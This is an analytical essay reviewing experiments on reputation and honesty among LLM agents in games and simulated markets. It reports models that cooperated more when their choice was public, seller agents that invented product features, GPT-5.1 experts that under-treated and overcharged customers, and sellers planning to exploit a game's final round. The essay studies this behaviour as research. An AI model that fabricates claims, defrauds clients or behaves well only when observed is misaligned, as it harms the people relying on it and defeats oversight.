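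Three reasoning models, Qwen3-8B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Olmo-3-7B-Think, cooperated 11.6 percentage points more often on average when their choice was public than when it was private. For two instruction-tuned models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B, the average difference was 3.9 points, and at some settings they cooperated more in private. Jung and colleagues report these differences only as group averages, so one model could account for much of the 11.6-point difference. All five models have 7 to 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models available to operators.

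Jung and colleagues also told each model its opponent's reputation, on a scale from −5 to 5. The reasoning models cooperated 53 percentage points more often with high-reputation opponents than with low-reputation ones, and the instruction-tuned models 37 points more often. The models therefore used other players' records much more than they protected their own. In a market of such agents, reputation would have a strong selection effect and a weak incentive effect.

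The increase of 11.6 points is hard to attribute to a stake in future standing, because the models had none. Each game lasted one round and there were no future opponents, so a model maximizing only its score in that game would have defected regardless of the notice. The models may have imitated people who behave better when others are watching, or acted as if the future opponents were real.

The notices differed in more than visibility. The public notice listed scores of +1 for cooperating and −1 for defecting, which suggests that cooperating is the right answer, while the private notice listed no scores. A fairer comparison would show the same scores in both conditions and tell the model in one condition that nobody else would ever see the scores.

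Jung and colleagues separately tested the effect of reminding models that maximising the immediate payoff might not produce the highest total score over the whole game, but in repeated games without reputations. Each model played 30 rounds against opponents that either sustained cooperation or exploited it. Without the reminder, Qwen3-8B's cooperation rate was 53 percentage points higher with the generous opponents than with the exploitative ones. With the reminder, the gap was 80 points, mainly because the model kept cooperating with the generous opponents.

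Qwen's written reasoning suggests that the reminder helped because Qwen had often calculated the expected payoff for the next move alone, as if the opponent's later choices were already fixed. Defecting is always better on that calculation. The reminder didn't change the payoffs, and it didn't give Qwen a new goal, since the prompt already asked for the highest total score. Llama-3.1-8B didn't improve with the same reminder.

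The paper's summary table makes the effect look larger than it was, because it compares Qwen's score after the reminder with the average score of all three reasoning models before it. Jung and colleagues also describe the sentence as a reminder that present actions affect future reputations, although it never mentions reputation. The result is good evidence that a model can have a long-term goal and still fail to plan for it. An operator who tells his translation agent to maximise a year's earnings may also have to remind it that today's job affects later ones.

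### When agents can choose their partners

Agents in a network can usually choose whom to deal with, which makes an incentive effect harder to isolate. In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (multi-agent systems), Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) built RepuNet, a system for groups of twenty agents. After an encounter, each agent writes short, scored assessments of its partner and itself. It may also gossip about the partner. It then decides whether it is willing to meet that partner again.

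Ren and colleagues tested RepuNet on three tasks with GPT-4o mini. In the first, agents played the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the second, they decided whether to join a voluntary programme to use less electricity, which helped the community but made their own homes less comfortable. In the third, an investor gave money to a trustee, who doubled it and could either share it as promised or keep more. The table gives the rates of cooperation, participation and successful investment at the end of the runs.

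| What agents could use | Prisoner's Dilemma | Electricity programme | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputations and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputations only | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip only | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Reputations made a very large difference, and gossip added only a few points more. This is consistent with the results from ALIGN, where gossip was the only way to learn about a stranger, because RepuNet's agents could also form opinions from direct encounters. In further runs of the Prisoner's Dilemma, RepuNet raised cooperation from 10% to 95% with a Qwen3 model and from 25% to 95% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

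Part of the improvement came about because agents with good reputations formed close groups and cut their links to those with bad ones, so cooperators met one another more often. Ren and colleagues didn't test visible reputations with random partners, which would have shown how much of the improvement remained without this sorting.

The electricity programme does show that some agents changed their own conduct. Prompts described half of the twenty agents as self-interested and half as public-spirited. Each agent decided individually whether to join, so agents couldn't raise the participation rate by avoiding others. A rate of 85% means that about seventeen agents took part. Even if all ten public-spirited agents joined, about seven self-interested ones must have joined too.

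Public-spirited agents also behaved differently with and without RepuNet. Without it, only about four agents in twenty joined, so at least six of those with public-spirited prompts stayed out. In the Prisoner's Dilemma without RepuNet, cooperation fell to 9%, so most of the supposedly cooperative agents were defecting by the end. They may have given up after others exploited them. If so, a system that keeps cooperators together could preserve good conduct without making agents worry about a bad reputation.

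Self-assessment is another possible cause. In RepuNet, each agent assesses its own trustworthiness, helpfulness and competence, and later reads that assessment. Agents in the comparison group had no such text. An agent that has repeatedly described itself as helpful may go on to act helpfully, much as it would follow a persona in its prompt. To rule this out, an experimenter could have agents write the same assessments but tell them that no other agent would see the assessments or learn how they had acted.

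Ren and colleagues also found that agents who cooperated more had better reputations, and they interpret this as a cycle in which good conduct and reputation reinforce each other. But the correlation would appear even if every agent ignored its own reputation. It is mainly evidence that the assessments tracked conduct, as the argument's second premise requires.

### What other agents' records do

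Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, ran a much larger experiment with fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Agents in about 4,400 small societies divided points for ten rounds and then made separate test decisions. The main tests didn't vary whether an agent's own choice would affect its later treatment, so they don't measure the effect of a stake in future standing. Chen uses "stakes" in the subtitle to mean that an agent loses something by giving points away, and "reputation" to mean the records of other agents.

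These experiments show how severely agents might punish someone with a bad record. In one version, two members of an agent's own group mistreated it for five rounds. The agent later divided 10 points between one of them and an uninvolved member of another group, and 14 of the 15 OpenAI models gave the offender almost nothing. The stronger models still did so fifteen rounds after the mistreatment ended, even if the offenders had apologised or returned the points they took. If agents in a market treated dishonest sellers this way, the loss in the no-cheating condition would be large and long-lasting.

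Chen's results suggest another explanation for cooperation in groups, that models copy what they see others do. With no history, GPT-6 Astra divided points evenly in 590 of 592 replies. When Chen gave it a scripted history in which each group favored its own members, the model gave its own group 5.6 points more than the other. It favored its group by 5 points when it saw only the other agents' part of that history, and showed almost no favoritism when it saw only its own part.

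A public record of conduct lets agents protect their reputations, but it also shows them what everyone else is doing. If most early reports in ALIGN or RepuNet describe cooperation, an agent that copies the majority will cooperate too. Conformity could explain some of the increase in cooperation in RepuNet, but it can't easily explain why o4-mini stopped helping when later points lost most of their value.

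### Games that models already know

As with other standard games, models may know the expected answer to the Prisoner's Dilemma from their training. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that memorisation was of little use in their tournaments, because match lengths were uncertain and the models played one another as well as classic strategies. But textbooks also commonly advise cooperating when the future is long and defecting when it is short, and Gemini could have applied that advice without any broader tendency to protect future income.

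Some agents in ALIGN cited the game's "Subgame Perfect Equilibrium", a set of strategies that remain best for each player at every point in the game. Their prompts could include information about which equilibria existed. Zhu and colleagues found that this information helped some weaker models but wasn't the main reason for cooperation.

The electricity and investment tasks in RepuNet look less like textbook exercises, and ALIGN also increased cooperation in a simulated investment game and a market. These results make it less likely that the effect is limited to well-known games, but they don't show that models would act the same way in a long job where the prompt doesn't lay out the choices and payoffs.

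### The effect of wording

Small changes to a prompt can produce or remove an effect. In Chen's experiment, a shared history made GPT-4.1 mini favor its own group by an extra 3.8 points out of 10, but the effect disappeared when Chen rewrote the same task in plain prose. Nine stronger models showed the effect under all four wordings of the task, though its size varied. Results from a single prompt are therefore especially weak evidence about small models like those that Jung and colleagues used.

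Results for GPT-4o mini differ even more. Payne and Alloui-Cros found that it cooperated in 87 to 96% of its moves. In Ren and colleagues' comparison group for RepuNet, the same model cooperated only 9% of the time, with the same payoffs. Ren and colleagues had told half of their agents to put their own interests first, and the agents also met different partners. If such differences can move a model from almost constant cooperation to almost constant defection, we can't infer much from either rate about how GPT-4o mini would treat a client.

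Experimenters can't avoid the problem by asking models what they would do, either. When a rival group mistreated its group in Chen's experiment, GPT-4.1 never said it would leave, but it left every time it could do so by giving up 3 of its 10 points.

Newer models may also behave differently from those in most of these experiments. In the ordinary rounds of Chen's study, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra all divided points evenly from the start. Even after seeing a history in which each group favored itself, Opus 5.5 gave its own group an advantage of only 0.8 points. A reputation system can do little to improve the conduct of a model that is already this fair in such a game, though it might do more in a harder setting.

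### Instructions that supply the goal

In most of these experiments, the researchers also gave the models goals. Payne and Alloui-Cros asked for the highest total score, as did Jung and colleagues in their repeated games. Ren and colleagues assigned either selfish or public-spirited personalities. Zhu and colleagues told their agents to pursue their own long-term interest and specified how much to value later points. Of the four possible reasons for an agent to protect its reputation, these experiments therefore mostly test the operator's instructions.

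The result is still useful to an operator who can write those instructions. The agents that stopped helping at a weight of 0.1 needed a goal that depended on later rounds and enough reasoning to see how a report would affect it. They didn't need to fear a bad reputation or remember an earlier punishment. This supports the view that the prospect of a penalty can influence a model whose parameters never change.

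When Zhu and colleagues lowered the weight on the future but kept the same payoffs and gossip, o4-mini went from helping almost every time to almost never helping. This also fits the earlier prediction that a concern for reputation disappears when the instruction changes. An operator who tells his translation agent to complete as many manuals as possible today also lowers the weight on the future, perhaps without realising it.

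## Experiments with language-model sellers

In most cooperation games, a player sees at once when its partner defects. The translation agent, however, can skip its second check and still deliver a document that looks complete. Researchers have built simulated markets in which language models can profit from such deception by selling goods or services that are worse than they claim. In some of these markets, a bad rating also reduces the seller's later sales.

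### Sellers that invent product features

Yang, Wang and colleagues ran the most detailed of these experiments in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026). They took 793,678 products from the catalogs of 3,350 real brands and had language models write the listings. Each market had 30 sellers, one per brand, who revised a listing over five or six rounds. They used four models (Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and repeated the experiment with 30 different sets of products.

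Suppose a seller knows that its jacket is windproof and machine-washable, and sees a rival advertise a waterproof one. The jacket's full catalog record includes other features that the researchers have withheld from the seller. If the seller adds "waterproof" and the full record doesn't support it, the claim counts as a fabrication. The fabrication rate is the share of added features that are fabrications. This measure is lenient, because a claim that the seller made up doesn't count if it happens to be true.

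Sellers were prompted to maximise long-run sales. They were told that omitting an attractive feature that a rival listed would lose them buyers, and that sales also depended on a star rating. They weren't told that false claims would lower the rating, so they had to discover this from their results.

Inventing features attracted buyers. Yang and colleagues had language models choose between an honest listing and the same listing with one invented feature, and every model chose the false listing at least 80% of the time.

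Asking sellers to be honest helped little in a separate test of six wordings, including a polite request, a strict rule and a checklist. Sellers under pressure to outsell their rivals still had fabrication rates of 43 to 93%, compared with 82 to 99% without any request for honesty. But the same prompts also included the instruction "Your ONLY objective is to beat competitors on attractiveness", and a second set of prompts included an instruction to ignore "generic disclaimers". The test therefore measures which of two conflicting instructions a model follows. A seller whose operator asked only for honesty might behave much better.

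### A penalty that allows for false complaints

A marketplace usually can't check whether a jacket is waterproof, but it can count complaints. In the simulation, some misled buyers complain, and so do a few satisfied ones by mistake. Yang and colleagues designed a penalty that uses only the seller's complaint rate, D, and its current rating, r, which runs from 0 to 1 (five stars). When D is above an allowance τ, the rating falls by

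penalty = c × (1 + λ × r) × (D − τ)

There is no penalty when D is at or below τ. The researchers set τ at about 0.075 and λ at about 3.6. They don't state the value of c, the overall severity, so the following example uses 0.5.

Suppose a seller with four stars (r = 0.8) misleads 40 of its 100 buyers. If half of the misled buyers and 5% of the other 60 complain, the complaint rate is 23%, which is 15.5 percentage points above the allowance. Ignoring the slight recovery in ratings each round, the seller's rating falls by 0.5 × 3.88 × 0.155, or about 0.30, from four stars to two and a half. An honest seller with 100 buyers would get about five mistaken complaints, and its rating would not fall.

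A one-star seller with the same complaint rate would lose only about two thirds of a star. Yang and colleagues penalise highly rated sellers more because they assume that buyers scrutinise trusted sellers less, so the same lie produces fewer complaints. A λ of 3.6 implies that misled buyers complain 4.6 times as readily about a seller with no stars as about one with five. That ratio is an assumption of the simulation, and the operators of a real marketplace would have to measure it.

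The allowance also leaves room for some dishonesty. With the complaint rates in the example, a seller could mislead five buyers in 100 without penalty. When the researchers explained the allowance to the sellers and told them to stay just below it, they couldn't judge where the limit was and had fabrication rates of 47 to 77%.

A marketplace could estimate how many complaints are mistaken by looking at the sellers with the fewest complaints. This works only if enough sellers are nearly honest. If most of them invent features, as most of these models did, the marketplace may allow for too many mistaken complaints and excuse some of the lying.

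Yang and colleagues compared their penalty with five other rating rules and with no penalty at all. For each, they added the share of buyers misled to the share of sales that honest sellers lost to false complaints. Their penalty had the lowest total with all four models. Honest sellers kept all their sales under it, compared with 91% under a penalty proportional to complaints.

Part of the benefit to buyers was a selection effect, because sellers with low ratings sold less whether or not they had stopped lying. A second experiment tested whether the penalty also changed what sellers wrote.

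### What made sellers stop

The second experiment compared four versions of the same seller, two that faced the penalty and two that kept a high rating whatever they claimed. The researchers also gave some sellers a short note between rounds. In the neutral note, they asked the seller to review the wording and organisation of its listing. In the corrective note, they pointed out that its rating and sales had fallen after its last change.

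| Can lying lower the rating? | Note to the seller | Effect on fabrication |
|---|---|---|
| No | None | Starting point for comparison |
| No | Neutral | Between 2 points lower and 4 points higher than with no note |
| Yes | Neutral | Almost the same as with the neutral note and no penalty |
| Yes | Corrective | 17 to 62 points lower than with the neutral note and no penalty |

The code added the corrective note only after a seller's rating had fallen. Each seller given the neutral note got it in the same rounds as a matching seller got the corrective note, so timing can't explain the difference.

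The penalty had almost no effect when it came with the neutral note. Sellers given that note saw their rating and sales every round and had instructions to maximise long-run sales. They lost sales when their ratings fell, yet they invented features about as often as sellers who lost nothing. They may not have connected the lost sales with their false claims, and they had only six rounds to do so. Qwen had similar trouble in the cooperation games until it got a reminder.

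With the corrective note, fabrication fell by 57 and 62 percentage points in the two open models, Gemma and Llama, and by 17 and 34 points in the two closed models, which fabricated less to begin with. In these tests, the note stayed in the prompt for every round after a seller's rating first fell. When the note appeared only in the round after a fall, sellers stopped inventing features until their rating recovered, then started again. Keeping the note in the prompt held Llama's fabrication at about 20% and Gemma's at 16%. If an operator removed the note, fabrication would probably rise again.

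In another version, the prompt stated every round that unsupported claims lead to complaints, a lower rating and fewer buyers. Fabrication stayed near 50%, compared with 6 to 31% with the corrective note.

In the earlier test of honesty requests, a warning about the penalty did lower fabrication for two models, to 48% for GPT-4.1 mini and 43% for Gemini, while Gemma and Llama remained at 81% and 72%. The warning ended by telling sellers to list only genuine features, which the repeated explanation didn't do. The two tests also used different prompts, so comparing them doesn't show how much the threat itself contributed.

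### Self-interest or obedience

Yang and colleagues conclude that the sellers became honest out of self-interest, because they lied when there was no penalty and lied less when lying reduced their sales. The researchers also had another model classify the sellers' written explanations. In 62 to 80% of the explanations from sellers who faced the penalty and received the corrective note, the seller blamed a fall in rating or sales on a claim it had added. Sellers almost never gave this explanation when there was no penalty for lying.

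But besides reporting a loss, the note attributed it to whatever the seller had last changed and included the instruction "Reverse that specific change this round." If the seller's last change was to add false claims, following this instruction would remove them, even if the seller had no interest in its sales. The longer-lasting note also included an instruction not to reintroduce the change. And because the note contained the explanation the researchers were looking for, a seller could have just repeated it.

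Yang and colleagues report that if the note appeared every round or spelled out the honesty rule, sellers became honest even where lying carried no penalty. They therefore used a note that appeared only after a real fall and never mentioned honesty. They give no figures for the other versions, but the result suggests that wording can make these models honest without any loss of sales.

The most informative further test would give sellers the same corrective note, in the same rounds, while keeping their rating and sales high. The instruction would be enough to explain their honesty if they still stopped inventing features, whereas continued invention would suggest that the actual loss matters. Since sellers might notice that the note contradicted their sales figures, the researchers could also give penalised sellers a note that reported the fall in rating but contained no instruction.

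It would also help to vary how much future business a seller could lose. A seller protecting its income should start inventing features again when it knows the market is about to close, while one following the note should not. The sellers in this experiment knew only that there would be "several rounds".

An operator could use such a note whichever explanation is right. Even if the model only follows an instruction that the controlling code adds, the model and code together still respond to a falling rating. An operator who is losing sales has a reason to install this code, but one who expects to earn more from false claims can leave it out, so the incentive still acts through the operator.

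The paper is a preprint, and all its models date from mid-2025 or earlier. The researchers set how often buyers complained and how strongly sales responded to ratings. In another experiment, the buyers were language models too, and their choices depended much more on price than on how a seller had treated them.

### Experts who know more than their customers

In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) studied a market for credence goods, services whose buyers can't tell what they needed. Four experts competed for four customers over 16 rounds, and GPT-5.1 played all of them. In each round, each customer was equally likely to have a big problem or a small one, and only the experts knew which.

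An expert could give a cheap treatment, which cost it 2 points and solved only small problems, or an expensive one, which cost it 6 points and solved both small and large ones. A customer whose problem was solved received 10 points, minus the price. Customers who stayed away received 1.6 points.

Experts could cheat in three ways. Under-treatment means giving the cheap treatment for a big problem, which leaves it unsolved. Over-treatment means giving the expensive treatment for a small problem. Overcharging means giving the cheap treatment and billing for the expensive one. The translation agent would overcharge if it billed for a full retranslation after a light edit.

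In half the markets, each expert kept the same numbered label throughout, so customers could recognise one that had cheated them. In the other half, the labels changed every round. Erlei and Meub also varied the experts' instructions. Some experts had no stated goal, while others were told to maximise their own payoff, to care only about fairness between themselves and the customer, or to maximise the total payoff of both. They ran 15 markets for each combination.

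Experts decided how they would treat every customer before learning who would visit them. The table shows the percentage-point change in how often they planned each kind of fraud when customers could identify them.

| Experts' goal | Under-treatment | Over-treatment | Overcharging |
|---|---|---|---|
| None stated | −5.7 | Not estimated | −2.1 |
| Own payoff | −0.4 | Not estimated | −1.8 |
| Fairness | +1.3 | +21.6 | +0.2 |
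| Total payoff | −7.4 | +11.3 | −11.7 |

The changes of 0.4, 1.3 and 0.2 points are small enough to be chance. Experts with no stated goal cheated a little less when customers could identify them, but experts told to maximise their own payoff hardly changed. The fair and total-payoff experts planned more over-treatment. One possible reason is that customers notice an unsolved problem but not an unnecessarily expensive solution, so concern for reputation can lead experts to over-treat rather than risk leaving a problem unsolved.

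That can't be the whole explanation, however. In other markets, where experts had to charge for the treatment they actually gave, identifiable fair experts planned 29 points less over-treatment and 13 points more under-treatment than unidentifiable ones.

Changing the instructions had a much larger effect than making experts identifiable. When experts were not identifiable, those given no goal under-treated nearly every customer who came to them with a big problem, while those told to care about fairness under-treated 2% of them. On this evidence, an operator who wants a translation agent to treat clients honestly would do better to state that goal in the prompt than to expect the agent to infer it from the prospect of repeat business.

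### Why theory predicted no effect

Erlei and Meub told all players that the game had 16 rounds, so by the unravelling argument a selfish expert had no reason to be honest even in the first round. Reputation was also private, meaning that customers never learned how an expert had treated anyone else, so an expert who cheated one customer risked losing only that customer's later visits.

The theory predicts that selfish experts will commit the same amount of fraud whether or not customers can identify them. The experts maximising their own payoff behaved close to this prediction, so their behavior is not evidence that GPT-5.1 would ignore a valuable public rating. The experts with no stated goal responded to being identifiable slightly more than the theory predicts for selfish players.

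People, too, respond more than the theory predicts. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter ran nearly the same game with human players in 2011, and Erlei and Meub compare the results. The table shows how often experts cheated the customers who visited them. Under-treatment is the share of big problems that received the cheap treatment.

| Experts | Under-treated, not identifiable | Under-treated, identifiable | Overcharged, not identifiable | Overcharged, identifiable |
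|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 73% | 64% | 79% | 62% |
| GPT-5.1, no stated goal | 100% | 87% | 62% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1, own payoff | 100% | 100% | 99% | 95% |
| GPT-5.1, fairness | 2% | 5% | 4% | 21% |
| GPT-5.1, total payoff | 6% | 3% | 7% | 7% |

Human experts under-treated and overcharged less when customers could identify them. Among GPT-5.1 experts with no stated goal, under-treatment fell but overcharging rose from 62% to 100%. These experts planned to overcharge slightly less than before, so the rise may mostly reflect which experts customers chose. The comparison with humans is less exact because human experts who attracted no customers received 1.6 points, while GPT-5.1 experts received none.

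Prices may explain part of the difference between people and GPT-5.1. In the markets with identifiable experts and no stated goal, experts who attracted customers charged on average 2.33 points for the cheap treatment and 4.73 for the expensive one. An expert who treated and billed everyone honestly at those prices would have gained 0.33 points on each small problem and lost 1.27 on each big one, an average loss of about half a point per customer.

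Such an expert had no future profit to protect, so the argument's first premise did not hold in this market. In the human experiment, the corresponding prices were 3.31 and 6.33 points, so an honest expert made an average profit of about 0.8 points per customer. Human experts therefore had a financial reason to keep customers, in addition to any reluctance they felt to cheat people who would recognise them. This fits Klein and Leffler's theory of the price premium.

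GPT-5.1 customers chose experts mainly on price, which drove prices down. Experts who had any customers had about three of the four on average, compared with 1.5 in the human markets. Customers also kept returning after experts cheated them. When experts were identifiable and were told to maximise their own payoff, the four customers together earned about 55 points over the whole game, compared with the 102 they would have earned by staying out of the market.

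A fairer test of whether GPT-5.1 protects its reputation would use public ratings, a final round that isn't known in advance, and prices that make honest work profitable. The customers would also need to avoid experts who cheat. Otherwise, an expert may be right to ignore its reputation, because cheating doesn't lose it customers.

### Ratings that buyers ignore

The same difficulty affects the market in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), which compares ratings with deposits. Ten GPT-4o sellers and ten GPT-4o buyers traded for ten rounds. A good product cost a seller 4 dollars to make and sold for 8, while a poor one cost 2 and sold for 3. A seller could also advertise a poor product as good, for a profit of 6 dollars. Buyers learned the true quality only after paying, and then rated the seller.

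In some runs, sellers could also attach a deposit of 8 dollars to a product they advertised as good. A deceived buyer could pay 1 dollar to challenge the claim and receive the deposit. Sellers passed off about 46 poor products as good per run with ratings alone, and 14 when deposits were also available. A successful challenge turned the seller's 6-dollar profit from a false claim into a 2-dollar loss, so deception was less profitable than honesty whenever buyers challenged more than one false claim in four.

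Lei and colleagues conclude that agents exploit the weaknesses of reputation systems. But they acknowledge in their appendices that buyers could afford everything on offer and bought it all in every condition. Ratings therefore didn't affect any seller's sales or prices. The experiment compares a deposit that sellers could lose with a rating that cost them nothing, so it can't show how well a stake in standing works.

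These sellers were surprisingly honest, considering how much they could have earned by lying. A seller that spent its whole budget on mislabelled poor products would have made 54 dollars a round, compared with 16 dollars for one that made only good products and sold them honestly. The sellers actually made about 12 dollars on average. With ratings alone, only 13% of sales were deceptive.

The sellers may have tried to protect their ratings, because the prompt warned them that some products might remain unsold. Or they may have been honest without considering their ratings. A version of the market with no ratings would help distinguish these possibilities, but the researchers didn't run one. When asked about their plans, every seller showed an intention to exploit the end of the game, although most of their sales were honest.

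Letting sellers exchange messages seems to have mattered as much as the deposit. In further runs, the researchers allowed messages and put sellers under financial pressure meant to encourage fraud, yet there were only 7 to 10 deceptive sales per run with ratings alone. Deposits reduced this to 1 or none under two kinds of pressure, but made little difference in a price war, where there were 8 deceptive sales with deposits and about 10 without.

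*Market Design Interventions for Safer Agentic AI* (Mehta, Nichols and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment that also tested deposits, with 250 human participants and about 5,000 rounds of product sales. It reports that AI agents deceived buyers, but did so less when their claims were backed by money. This supports using deposits where someone can verify a claim, as with the printer's money in the translation example.

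Buyers can also fail to use accurate ratings. *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulated a used-car market in which one dishonest party ran up to nine of the twelve seller identities. These identities always sold poor cars and advertised them as better ones. Honest sellers kept nearly perfect ratings, while the dishonest identities' ratings fell to 40 or 50%. Buyers saw these ratings but didn't use the difference consistently.

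Buyers avoided many of the bad cars. When nine of the twelve seller identities were dishonest, those nine received only 10 to 17% of sales revenue. In a market with six dishonest identities, asking buyers to compare the price, description and rating before purchase reduced the dishonest share by about 30%. The researchers had fixed the dishonest sellers' conduct in advance, so these results reflect which sellers buyers chose, not any change in how those sellers behaved. Sellers could also abandon a bad name easily, because an identity whose rating fell below 30% could return under a new name with a rating of 80%.

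### Agents already in use

No published study seems to have measured whether deployed agents behave better because of their ratings. The best field data come from the ERC-8004 registries. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* covers identities, advertised skills and feedback, but has no independent measure of whether the agents did their jobs honestly.

The ratings are too unreliable to substitute for such a measure. Xiong and colleagues looked for groups of reviewers who appeared to be acting together under false identities. They flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base. Once they removed the flagged feedback, 15.8% of rated agents on Ethereum had no valid ratings left, along with 77.9% on BNB Smart Chain and 86.8% on Base. An agent's score in this data may therefore rise because its work improved or because it received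 fake reviews.

Counting agents can also exaggerate how much evidence there is. Of the wallets that own agents, 1% hold 58.5% of registered agents on Ethereum and 54.9% on Base. If one operator changes the code behind a thousand agents after a bad review, a researcher who treats them as independent will count that one response a thousand times.

A researcher could measure conduct directly by ordering work and checking it. She could, for example, have a few hundred translation agents translate the same safety manual, ask experts to count the errors, and publish accurate ratings for a randomly chosen half of the agents. A month later, she could send a second manual to every agent, whatever its rating. Fewer errors among the rated agents than the unrated ones would be evidence of an incentive effect. To learn whether the model, the prompt or the controlling code had changed in response, she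 would also need the operators' records, which the registries don't contain.
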